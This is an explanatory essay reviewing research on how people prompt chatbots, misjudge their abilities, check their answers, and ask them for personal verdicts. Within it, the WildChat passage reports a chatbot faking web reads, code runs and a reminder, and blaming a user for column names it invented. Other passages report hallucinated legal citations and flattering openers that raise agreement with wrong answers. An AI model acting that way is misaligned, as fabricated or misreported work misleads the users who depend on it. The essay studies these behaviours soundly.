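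*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) argues that chat interfaces expose a problem that earlier interfaces mostly hid. To form an intention, people have to imagine what will happen. A writer about to type a very long heading in a word processor can picture it spilling across the page, and shortens it before typing. This requires a decent mental model of the word processor. Most people have no comparable model of a chatbot, so they can't picture what a given message will lead to. The "gulf of envisioning" is the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt that anticipates how the model could produce a good result.

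Subramonyam and colleagues describe three gaps in what users know. The *capability gap* is not knowing what the model can do, and therefore what task to give it. A tenant may not realize that the chatbot can compare a lease clause with a statute, or that it can't see the lease. The *instruction gap* is not knowing how to tell the model what is wanted. Their example is a request to write a toast for Taylor. A much better request mentions that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring, that the toast should be warm and last about five minutes, and that it should include a joke and good wishes for the golf course. The person asking knows these details so well that they may not think to include them. The *intentionality gap* is not knowing what to expect of the output. A tenant who doesn't know whether a good answer would be a number, a list of possibilities or a quotation from the lease won't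 notice that "sixty days" alone is the wrong kind of answer.

A calculator has almost none of these gaps because its functions are fixed and its results are repeatable. A chatbot's user can clarify a vague request in later messages, but Subramonyam and colleagues warn that this can turn into a guessing game. They also warn that people tend to fixate on the first example they see. A mediocre first toast may therefore shape the later drafts.

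Their account is theoretical, and models have probably narrowed the instruction gap since 2024 by getting better at inferring what people want. But *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the gulf of envisioning among the main challenges for designers. Better inference doesn't close the gulf, because no model can infer from the name Taylor that there is a retirement party.

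The folk theories suggest why people leave out this kind of detail. Users who think of the model as a database write a short query, because extra words don't help a lookup, while those who think of it as a human adviser wait to be asked for details. Either theory could lead the tenant to type the same seven words and leave out the lease.

### What programmers took for granted

Researchers reading chat logs have to infer what users believe, for example from requests that make sense only if the chatbot has a certain ability. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for such requests in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations. The users talked to a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, and agreed to share their transcripts in exchange for free access.

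WildChat suits this purpose because its technical settings are public. The chatbot could only read and write text. It couldn't search the web, open files, run code or see earlier conversations, so when a user assumed it had one of these abilities, the researchers could be sure it didn't.

They began with 11,429 English-language conversations that contained code in Python, a popular programming language. Language models narrowed these down to likely cases, and at least one researcher read every remaining candidate. The judgments were not easy. When three of the researchers labeled the same 30 conversations, their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. It rose to 0.72 after they discussed the cases and tightened a definition. After removing duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, they had 754 candidates, of which 450 contained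 at least one of eight mistaken assumptions:

| Assumed ability | Conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 221 | Giving a link to documentation and asking the chatbot to learn from it |
| Calculating exactly | 85 | Asking for the value of an integral |
| Running code | 84 | Asking the chatbot to run a program and test whether it works |
| Producing images, sound or other non-text output | 62 | Asking for a picture of a three-headed horse |
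| Remembering earlier conversations | 8 | Asking for a message sent in a previous session |
| Using the user's own computer | 7 | Asking the chatbot to copy code to the clipboard |
| Knowing the latest software | 6 | Asking it to update code for the newest version of a library |
| Clearing the conversation on command | 5 | Typing only "clear" |

Some conversations count in more than one row. The 450 are just under 4% of the starting set, but this is a minimum, because the automated screening will have missed some. In an earlier random sample of 500 conversations, the researchers flagged 50 using broader definitions.

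The link requests show how a missing ability can cause trouble several steps later. One user gave the address of a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyze it. The chatbot couldn't open the file, so it wrote code for columns named Month, Day and Hour. The real file had a single column for date and time. When the program crashed, the chatbot told the user to make sure the columns existed in the dataset, without mentioning that it had invented the names. The user could have avoided the crash by pasting in the first few lines of the file, but the chatbot didn't suggest it.

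O'Brien and colleagues sorted the chatbot's responses to impossible requests into five overlapping types. The chatbot refused, complied with a caveat, substituted a different task (such as writing a program to draw the requested picture), attempted the task without saying how, or pretended. Attempting the task without saying how is harmless for 1 + 1, but in one case it produced an average temperature for the Earth of 0.6 kelvin, about 250 degrees too cold. When the chatbot pretended, it described the contents of pages it hadn't opened, presented invented output as the result of running code, and told one user that it had set a reminder to make a phone call in two days.

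Only 31% of the 450 conversations contained an explicit refusal. The share was 63% when people asked for pictures and other non-text output, 36% for running code, 26% for calculations and 25% for reading web pages. A text-only chatbot can't easily fake a picture, but it can write a convincing summary of a web page it has not accessed.

These differences seem to affect whether users learn. Using scrambled internet addresses as a rough stand-in for individual people, the researchers found that 18% of those who assumed web access did so in two or more separate conversations. The figure was 10% for running code and 9% for calculations. Nobody asked for a picture in more than one conversation. One explanation is that users drop a mistaken belief when they see the chatbot fail, but grow more confident in it when the chatbot fakes a success. Another is that people who were refused a picture went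 elsewhere and disappeared from the log, while those who got a fake page summary had a reason to return. The data can't show which explanation is right, but in either case the users who remain would hold more of the mistaken beliefs that the chatbot doesn't correct.

Users may ask for something impossible without believing the chatbot can do it. Some were probably testing it, and others had pasted in a homework assignment without thinking about which parts the chatbot could do. The researchers noticed signs of coursework in 18% of the 450 conversations. They therefore refer to potential misconceptions.

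The conversations are also old, and many chatbots can now read web pages, run code and make pictures, so the users' assumptions have partly come true. But users can still misjudge what a chatbot can do, because abilities vary with the product, the subscription and the settings, while the text box usually looks the same. A user who learned in 2024 that chatbots can't open links is now wrong about many of them, and may waste time copying out pages that the chatbot could fetch. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that products show, somewhere outside the conversation, which common abilities are missing, because the model's own account of what it can do is unreliable.

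### What people didn't type and what they didn't take up

A medical experiment led by researchers at the University of Oxford provides the clearest evidence that a good model can be of little use to the person consulting it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as though the participant were the patient. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

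Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions a sensible person should consider. Each scenario included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to pick out what was important, as real patients do.

The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one running on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and they mostly used search engines or trusted sites such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

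The models did well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full scenario and asked the questions directly. They did less well in conversation with a participant, and the participants' final answers were worse still. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
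| Somewhere in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group named a relevant condition more often than any of the chatbot groups. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of all chatbot users combined, so its success rate was at most about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. About 43% of all participants chose correctly, compared with the 20% expected from random choice among five options. The models alone had averaged only 56% on this task, so chatbot users' scores had less room to fall below the models' scores.

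The middle row of the table lets us separate two kinds of failure. On average, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full scenario, but in about 69% of conversations with participants, a drop of 26 points. The share fell by at least another 34 points in the participants' own answers, so more was lost after the model had mentioned a relevant condition than before.

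Part of the earlier loss comes from information people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's opening message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and nine never did. With so few transcripts, the true share of incomplete opening messages could be from about 36% to 70%.

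Omission can't account for all of it, however. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which invite a reply about stress. The models also made mistakes. One focused on the mention of Saudi Arabia, which wasn't important to the case. Another recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two participants described a bleed on the brain in very similar words. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

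At least half of the participants whose conversation included a relevant condition left it out of their final answer. The models rarely suggested only one condition, so these participants were usually choosing from several rather than ignoring a single diagnosis. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Participants then listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they would have done nearly as well by picking from the model's suggestions at random. The right answer often appeared alongside wrong ones that sounded just as reasonable, and participants had little basis for choosing between them. Two of those who explained their decisions seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one remarked that it had seemed pretty confident.

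A follow-up experiment suggests that the loss doesn't come from the chat format alone. Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time after consulting the same three chatbots. They may have passed on the scenario more thoroughly than people did, or drawn on medical knowledge they were supposed to lack. Their results also barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard, so developers can't rely on simulated patients to find these problems.

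The study has limits. Participants were reading about symptoms, not feeling them, and had nothing at stake beyond a payment of £2.25. All three models date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model like today's leading ones. A newer model might well ask better questions and offer fewer wrong suggestions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but are unsure whether this would help real users or only widen the gap between how a model performs alone and how it performs with a user. The 2024 trial, in which GPT-4 alone did much better than doctors who could consult it, offers some precedent for a widening gap.

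The experiment also shows a limit to the advice to give the model the text it needs. The tenant can paste in an existing document, but a person with a headache has to write one, and to do that well they must already know that a sudden onset matters more than what they had for dinner. Doctors get around this by interviewing patients. For questions about symptoms, a chatbot that asks before answering would probably help more than telling users to supply more text, though it would only reduce omissions and wouldn't help users choose from a mixed list.

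### Questions about the chatbot's own past

For some questions, typing more doesn't help. Suppose a teacher pastes a student's essay into a chatbot and asks whether the chatbot wrote it. The teacher has supplied the full text, as Willison recommended, but neither the essay nor the model's weights record which conversation the essay came from. Unless the product can look up that conversation, the model can only judge from the style.

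A "yes" is evidence only if the chatbot says it more often about its own essays than about other people's. Suppose that a chatbot wrote 30% of the essays in a class, and that it says yes to 60% of all essays, whoever wrote them. The chance that it wrote an essay to which it said yes is then

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.3

which is what the teacher could have assumed before asking. Style may push the answer slightly in the right direction, but the teacher has no way of knowing how far, and a student who writes plain, conventional prose is the one most likely to be accused wrongly.

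O'Brien and colleagues describe a user in the WildChat logs who relied on an earlier session that the chatbot couldn't see. The user opened a conversation by pasting in a script and saying that the two of them had been working on some code earlier and needed to finish it. The chatbot described the script in general terms. The user objected that they had been working in Google Colab, an online programming tool, on someone else's code, and that the chatbot had been supplying corrections. Later the user insisted that they had already provided the script. All of this may have been true, but the chatbot had no access to the session containing the corrections. The user seems not to have realized that they needed to paste in the old conversation, or at least a list of the changes so far.

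Users could not tell from the chatbot's replies to such requests what it had access to. Another user asked it to repeat an earlier message, and it correctly explained that it kept nothing from one conversation to the next. A third user's laptop had died in the middle of a discussion about physics, and the chatbot offered to continue the discussion as if it still had access to it. All three users were talking to the same system, which had no memory of earlier conversations in any of these cases.

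Many products now save notes about their users or can search their old chats, so the programmer's request might work today. The teacher's request still wouldn't work, because the product would search the teacher's chats, and any conversation that produced the essay would be in the student's account.

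## When users check an answer, and when they do not

Trust is an attitude that may lead to reliance, which is an action researchers can observe, according to *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). A tenant who thinks chatbots make things up may still give notice on the date a chatbot suggests, because the reply looks fine and the lease is packed away. Another tenant may think highly of chatbots and check the lease anyway. A survey about trust therefore can't show whether people check answers.

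People may also check a tool that they trust. Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, watched 16 people repair faulty database queries, mostly with ChatGPT available. The participants rated its answers highly for trust, yet 13 of them ran candidate queries on the database to see what came back. Running a query is quick, which made checking easy, but a query can run without error and still return the wrong rows. Participants finished 32 tasks with ChatGPT available, and nine of the resulting queries were wrong.

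### What a check is worth

Suppose a user gets 100 answers from a chatbot, and 10 of them are wrong. The user checks 30 of the answers, picked at random, and a check exposes an error 80% of the time. On average, three of the wrong answers are among the 30. The user catches 2.4 of them, and the other 7.6 errors get through. As a formula,

errors that get through = N × e × (1 − c × d)

where N is the number of answers, e the share that are wrong, c the share the user checks, and d the share of errors that a check exposes.

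Choosing better which answers to check would help far more than checking more carefully. Even if every check were perfect, seven errors would get through, because the user does not check 70 of the answers. If the same 30 checks covered eight of the 10 wrong answers, only 3.6 errors would get through, with d still at 80%.

This user also can't easily learn how accurate the chatbot is. They notice 2.4 of the 10 mistakes in every 100 answers, so unless they discover the others later, the chatbot will seem about 98% accurate instead of 90%.

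A check saves e × d × L on average, where e is the error rate, d is the chance that the check catches an error, and L is the time lost to a missed error. Suppose d is 0.8 and a missed error takes an hour to fix. At an error rate of 10%, a check saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes. At 1%, it saves about half a minute. A two-minute check is therefore worth doing at the 10% rate but not at 1%, even though each missed error still takes an hour to fix.

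Checking less as chatbots improve is often sensible, but it can cancel out the improvement. Someone who checks every answer from a chatbot with a 10% error rate, and catches 80% of the errors, misses two errors per 100 answers. If they switch to a chatbot with a 3% error rate and stop checking, they miss three.

The tenant's case is different because L is so large. Suppose a wrong notice date costs a month's rent of $1,500, and opening the lease takes five minutes, which the tenant values at $2.50. Checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 2.50/(0.8 × 1,500), or about 0.2%, so the tenant should open the lease even if the chatbot is wrong only once in 400 answers.

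### When the search tool is wrong

Users don't know e or d, so their behavior has to be studied by experiment. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), who worked at Microsoft, asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service. For each pair of SUVs they were shown, participants had to choose the one with more cargo space for its length. The researchers gave 51 participants a search tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences, and the rest an ordinary search engine built on Bing.

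Each person made five choices, and the first four were routine. The fifth involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Nothing on the screen marked this choice as harder than the others.

| | LLM tool | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Searches per choice | 1.9 | 2.5 |
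| Correct on the routine choices | 95% | 92% |
| Correct on the 4Runner choice | 47% | 93% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

On the routine choices, the LLM tool saved about half the time, and the small difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. On the 4Runner choice, the tool gave 27 of the 51 people a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. The other 24 got a right answer and chose the right one. None of the 27 asked again about either vehicle, so c was in effect zero and the users were exactly as accurate as the tool.

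Accuracy depended on how people asked. Thirty people made a single query, and seven of them got the right answer. Those seven tended to reword the question, while most of the others pasted it in whole. Eleven people broke the problem into four or more queries, and all got accurate figures. They happened to ask in a way that the model handled better, and they don't seem to have been checking its answers, since none had received a wrong one first. Participants rated the LLM tool and the search engine as equally reliable, which suggests that those who got wrong figures never found out.

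The comparison is a little unfair to the LLM users, who had no links to open and could check an answer only by asking the same tool again. The experiment also took place in spring 2023, and a current chatbot with search might well find the right cargo space. The experiment shows how people behaved when the tool gave a wrong answer without warning, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens now.

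In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people an LLM tool built on GPT-3, which they chose because its token probabilities were available. As a warning, the tool highlighted a measurement in red for some participants if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. The "60" in the earlier notice-period example had a probability of 30%, so it would have been red. Another group saw both the red highlights and green ones for more probable measurements, and a control group saw plain text.

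On the choice where the model was likely to err, 26% of the control group chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colors. The highlights worked by prompting people to ask again. Some people began with one complex query comparing the two vehicles. Among those who saw highlights, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question when the model's figures were good, and 15 of 31 did so when the figures were doubtful. In the control group, only 2 of 19 followed up on either choice. The highlights therefore led people to check more often when the answer was doubtful, which is when checking helped most in the worked example.

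A real product would struggle to match this. The researchers put the correct measurements in the model's prompt for every query except the first one about the last pair. A red figure there was a good sign of an error, and asking again was likely to produce the right answer. Token probabilities aren't always such a good guide to accuracy, and Spatharioti and colleagues note that training on human preferences can make them worse. Even with these advantages, more than 40% of the people who saw highlights chose the wrong vehicle.

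### Some people always check and others never do

Yazan and colleagues had 199 participants answer six multiple-choice questions, each with a reply from a GPT-4.1 chatbot already on the screen. Three of the replies were wrong, which the participants didn't know. They could check a reply by clicking a button that opened Google results for the question, or by using any other site or chatbot. A browser extension logged the pages they opened.

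The researchers had trouble finding good questions because current models could answer most of the ones that earlier models got wrong. They chose questions where details are easy to miss and sources disagree. One question was which animals, other than primates, were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, based on a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and several sources credit the elephants.

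Most people checked either every answer or none. Eighty-two opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open such pages. People opened them somewhat more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but whether the reply was wrong made no detectable difference (p = 0.92). Only about 1% of the ordinary pages they opened came from the chatbot's own links.

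The random checking in the worked example is therefore fairly realistic, except that some users check more than others. If 30% of users check everything and the rest check nothing, an average of 7.6 errors per 100 answers still gets through, but the users who check miss two of the 10 errors while the rest miss all 10.

Opening more ordinary web pages didn't make people more accurate. The design of the experiment probably explains much of this. The researchers had chosen the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong reply, so anyone who searched could easily find a page that favored the elephants. Yazan and colleagues also think that people treated one matching page as enough to confirm what the chatbot had told them. In the SUV experiment, by contrast, ordinary search often led to pages comparing the vehicles, and people using it did very well.

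People who consulted other AI sources (other chatbots or Google's AI summaries) were more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest this is because chatbots can combine many web sources efficiently, and they recommend using a second AI tool to check answers. Their results only partly support this advice. People did no better on questions where they consulted more AI sources than they usually did, so those who use several tools may just be more accurate in general. The link was also statistically significant only when the first chatbot was right, so a second AI source may have done more to reassure people who had a right answer than to expose wrong ones. Two chatbots can easily give the same wrong answer if they read the same misleading pages.

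The warm version of the chatbot began every reply with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the reply was wrong, people with the warm chatbot had about twice the odds of agreeing with it (p = 0.03). The increase was almost as large for right replies but narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), so warmth may make people more agreeable in general. Warmth had no significant effect on how often people checked or how accurate they were. Only seven people mentioned it when explaining how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them cited it as a reason for distrust.

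Some participants made the opposite mistake and rejected right answers. When people thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot, they were far less likely to agree with it. This made them more accurate when the reply was wrong and less accurate when it was right. Overall, it slightly lowered accuracy, even though half the replies were wrong. With a chatbot that is usually right, the same suspicion would lower accuracy more. The evidence isn't conclusive because people rated the difficulty after answering, and someone who had just rejected a reply had a reason to call the question hard.

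Yazan and colleagues also describe people who preferred web search for every question as underreliant. The term doesn't quite fit, because checking a right answer takes time but doesn't mean rejecting it. Preferring search was also reasonable in a test where half the replies were wrong.

People familiar with AI terms such as "token" and "hallucination" didn't check answers more often, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they judged what they found more critically. This is modest evidence for Mishra's suggestion that misunderstanding chatbots leads to misplaced trust.

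These participants may not be typical. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned that they had to install the browser extension. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. They meant to remove people who weren't trying, but extreme overreliance would look much the same.

### What people reply

Records of real conversations avoid artificial tasks, but they show only what people typed. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), Biswas and Lin of the University of Pittsburgh paired 489,283 chatbot answers with the user's next message. The conversations came from WildChat and from ShareChat, a collection that people had shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation, and the percentages below are shares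 of these.

The model invoked research, reports, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The sentence "Official guidance requires sixty days' notice" sounds as if it has a source, but it gives a tenant no link to open. Appeals to authority and web addresses were almost uncorrelated, so an appeal to authority was a poor sign that an answer would include a link.

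The ratio of about 24 to 1 is uncertain. Biswas and Lin detected authority language by matching word patterns, and in a small audit only 67% of the matches were genuine. Correcting for this lowers the 31.9% to about 21% and the ratio to about 16 to 1. The records may also have lost links that users saw. Written web addresses appear in only 0.5% of the answers from Perplexity, a product that searches the web, and about 40% of the Perplexity answers with wording that looked like a citation had no source in the record.

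Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. Biswas and Lin define checking as asking for evidence or confirmation, such as "What is your source?", and challenging as disputing the answer or offering a correction. A language model labeled the replies. A person who reviewed 200 examples of each kind agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels, but nobody measured how many cases the model missed.

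The logs can't show how often people checked answers, because they don't record clicks or searches in other tabs. A tenant who looks up the law, finds that the chatbot was right and moves on to the next question counts as having accepted the answer. The logs could miss a lot of this checking. In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, about 40% of participants sent the chatbot at least one message, while 72% opened at least one outside page, which a chat log would not have recorded.

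The 28.7% also includes weak checks. Someone who types "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that may have made the mistake. Liu and colleagues had 77 people solve a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip with a GPT-4 chatbot, and planted plausible errors in its answers. Some of the people who let more errors through hesitated over an answer, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted the error anyway. People who let more errors through also tended to skip the task instructions at the start and copy whole sections of the chatbot's replies. People who caught more errors read the task carefully first and often edited what they pasted. These findings are correlations, so they don't show that reading the instructions would have helped the others catch more errors.

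As in Yazan's experiment, a minority did much of the questioning. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five checkable exchanges, users questioned or disputed at least about 71% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) or information (12%) than when they wanted writing (5%). Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one, mostly because some conversations contain more questioning throughout. The link largely disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation.

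The wording of an answer was a much weaker predictor of how users responded. Uncertain language was associated with a 10% higher ratio of checking to accepting and a 4% higher ratio of challenging to accepting. A hedge such as "this may vary" in the reply to the tenant would therefore probably do little to make them ask for the source.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have good reason to check a language model's citations. They can look up a decision in a legal database within minutes, and citing one that doesn't exist can bring a fine, an angry client and a damaged reputation. Yet in Mata v. Avianca, an early and widely reported case, attorneys in a New York federal court cited decisions that an AI system had invented. The court imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes the court's finding that two of the lawyers had acted in bad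 faith, partly through "conscious avoidance."

Willison hoped at the time that the story would keep lawyers from making similar mistakes, but in May 2025 called that assumption naive. By then Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had listed 116 cases from 12 countries in his database of court decisions that deal with AI-hallucinated material. By the end of the year the database had an estimated 712 cases, about 90% of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The count had reached 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

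New cases may now be declining. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, but delays in adding cases to the database could account for some of it. The 712 cases counted by the end of 2025 and the 1,390 from 2026 add up to 2,102, which is 232 short of the total, probably because many older decisions were added late. The counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way.

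Most of the American entries in the database involve people representing themselves. Vaquill downloaded the data in October 2026 and found 885 such entries out of 1,492, compared with 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October, so nearly all of these lawyers could have learned from Mata v. Avianca.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who headed the AI subcommittee at a firm with its own AI policy and training for over 200 staff. He still filed a brief with quotations that didn't exist. When he learned of the problem, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. The cases were real, so a quick search for their names would not have revealed the error. As with the typical error in HalluHard,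 someone had to read the source to find it.

These lawyers show that a warning doesn't guarantee a check. A warning can change what a lawyer believes about chatbots, but the lawyer still has to open every cited decision, even at the end of a long day and after 20 good citations. Some may have thought the warning applied only to other products. Courts identified the tool in only 117 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. About half of those 117 named ChatGPT or another GPT model, but between 30 and 40 named a product sold to lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

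The database can't show that warnings generally fail, because a lawyer who heeds one and removes an invented case leaves no entry. It also can't supply an error rate. Charlotin includes a decision only if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference, and makes no attempt to track every false citation. The number of entries depends on several quantities that nobody has measured:

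entries = F × h × (1 − c × d) × w

F is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, and h is the share of drafts that contain hallucinated material. As before, c is the share of drafts that people check, and d is the share of errors that a check exposes. The last factor, w, is the chance that a court notices the error and writes about it in a decision that reaches the database.

If American lawyers had prepared 100,000 filings with AI in 2026, the 361 entries would be about 0.4% of them, or 0.007% if they had prepared five million. Both totals are guesses, and neither percentage would include errors that no court noticed. Countries are also hard to compare, since Charlotin told Robert that coverage of the United States is strong partly because its court records are more accessible.

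The recent decline is ambiguous for the same reason. Better models would reduce h, as Charlotin believes, but more checking would also reduce the number of entries. So would a shift from invented cases to misdescribed real ones, which are harder for courts to notice. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. That is plausible given how many documents lawyers file, but to find the rate, researchers would have to draw a random sample of filings, establish which ones involved AI, and look up every citation in them.

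## Asking a chatbot what to think or do

A tenant who asks a chatbot "Should I move out in March?" can't check the answer the way a lawyer can look up a doubtful citation. The tenant may move and come to love the new apartment or regret it, but will never find out how staying would have gone.

Cheng and colleagues measured how often people leave the judgment to a chatbot when they ask personal questions of this kind, and tested what makes them do it more.

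### Four pairs of requests

The researchers sorted personal requests into four tasks. Two concern what the user believes and two concern what the user does. Each task has an oracle role, in which the model supplies the conclusion or the wording, and a counterpart in which the user does. The tenant could phrase a request either way:

| Task | Oracle request | Rewritten request |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Interpreter: "Does this text mean my landlord is angry?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways to read this text?" |
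| Judging | Evaluator: "Is it unfair of me to leave early?" | Deliberator: "How might a tenant and a landlord each see leaving early?" |
| Choosing | Decision-maker: "Should I move out in March?" | Strategist: "What are my options, and what would each one cost?" |
| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write to my landlord and say I'm leaving." | Editor: "Here's my message. Make it firmer but still polite." |

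When the model acts as an editor, it is being used as a text tool: the user supplies a text that already contains what they want to communicate, and the model rewords it. The other three roles fit the text-tool picture less well, because a model that lists how landlords tend to view tenants leaving early is drawing on its weights rather than on text the user supplied.

A request can still be an oracle request when the user pastes in text. A tenant who asks whether the landlord is angry may include the landlord's message, as Willison would recommend, but the message may not show the landlord's mood.

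Cheng and colleagues counted only explicit requests, so the figures leave out anyone who describes a bad day without asking for anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, labeled the messages. Two experts also labeled 219 of them and agreed with the model about as well as they agreed with each other, but nearly three labels in ten still differed. The labels are good enough to compare large groups of messages, though many individual ones are debatable.

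### What people ask

Personal guidance is a small part of chatbot use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) puts it at about 6% of conversations, mostly about health, careers, relationships and money.

To see how people phrase such requests, Cheng and colleagues used WildChat and ThoughtTrace, a newer public collection of 8,526 prompts from 1,058 people. In both, more than 90% of the personal requests about beliefs took the oracle form. Requests about actions split more evenly, with the oracle form making up about 45% of those about choosing what to do and a little over half of those about writing.

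The 90% figure may mostly show that people talk to chatbots in ordinary language. The researchers devised a counterpart for every oracle role, whether or not people commonly use that counterpart. "Was I rude?" is how people normally ask a friend that question, and hardly anyone would ask a friend for a range of perspectives on it.

Public logs may also differ from private use, so Cheng and colleagues built a tool that labels a person's ChatGPT or Claude history and shares the labels but not the conversations. To qualify, people had to regularly use a chatbot for personal matters and have had more than 50 conversations. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 completed the study. Their histories included 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The sample therefore consisted of heavy users who were willing to share their data.

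Among their personal requests, the oracle share rose over time (r = 0.80 across three-month periods), though the correlation doesn't show how steep the rise was. The early data are also thin, with 82 messages from three people in the first period, compared with 23,714 from all 52 in the last. Oracle requests went from 7.3% to 13.0% of all messages, but this trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and the 7.3% amounts to six messages.

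From September 2024 to August 2026, the odds that a message about work or learning asked for editing also fell by about 15% a year, and the odds that it asked for ghost-writing fell by 20% a year. The odds that it asked for a judgment rose by 49% a year. This fits the fall in writing's share of ChatGPT use, and means that text-tool requests became a smaller share of these messages even among people who used chatbots a lot.

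The donors had a poor idea of how they used chatbots. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role, and picking at random from the eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers. They tended to overestimate the non-oracle roles. Decision-maker was the most common role in the data but came fourth in the donors' own accounts, while deliberator was second to last in the data but came second in their accounts.

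Some of this mismatch may come from the survey questions. The survey described the deliberator role as "Help me get more information to make a judgment." Someone who asks "Was my manager unfair?" and then thinks over the reply could honestly choose that description because it fits their purpose, while the model, which has only the wording, labels the message as a request for a verdict. The survey also asked about the past six months, although some of the donors' histories went back years.

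When the donors saw their results, 35 expressed surprise. One wrote, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" But 25 said they used AI about the right amount, 23 said they used it more than they would like, and four said they used it less than they would like. Nineteen said they intended to rely on it less as an oracle. They had just seen charts that described their requests as "Tell me what to think or do," an unflattering label that may have influenced their answers, and nobody checked whether they changed their habits.

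### Whether the chatbot invites it

People might make oracle requests because of what they believe about AI or because of how the chatbot replies. Cheng and colleagues tested the first explanation by having 520 Americans discuss a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to ask for a raise. About half knew that they were talking to an AI. The researchers told the others that their partner was another participant, but it was one of the same three models, playing a person and replying after realistic delays.

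Oracle requests made up 20.0% of the messages to the acknowledged AI and 11.1% of those to the supposed human. Most of the difference came from requests for a decision. The difference remained when the researchers excluded 68 people who hadn't found the supposed human believable.

However, the models wrote differently when they were playing people, so participants may have been responding to the replies instead of to their beliefs about AI. The best test is the first message, which participants wrote before seeing any reply. The shares in first messages were 29.7% and 26.4%, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.40). But with one first message from each of 520 people, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 11 points, more than the gap over the whole conversation, so beliefs may still have an effect. People asked the AI for more verdicts, but the experiment doesn't show how much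 of this came from what they thought it was.

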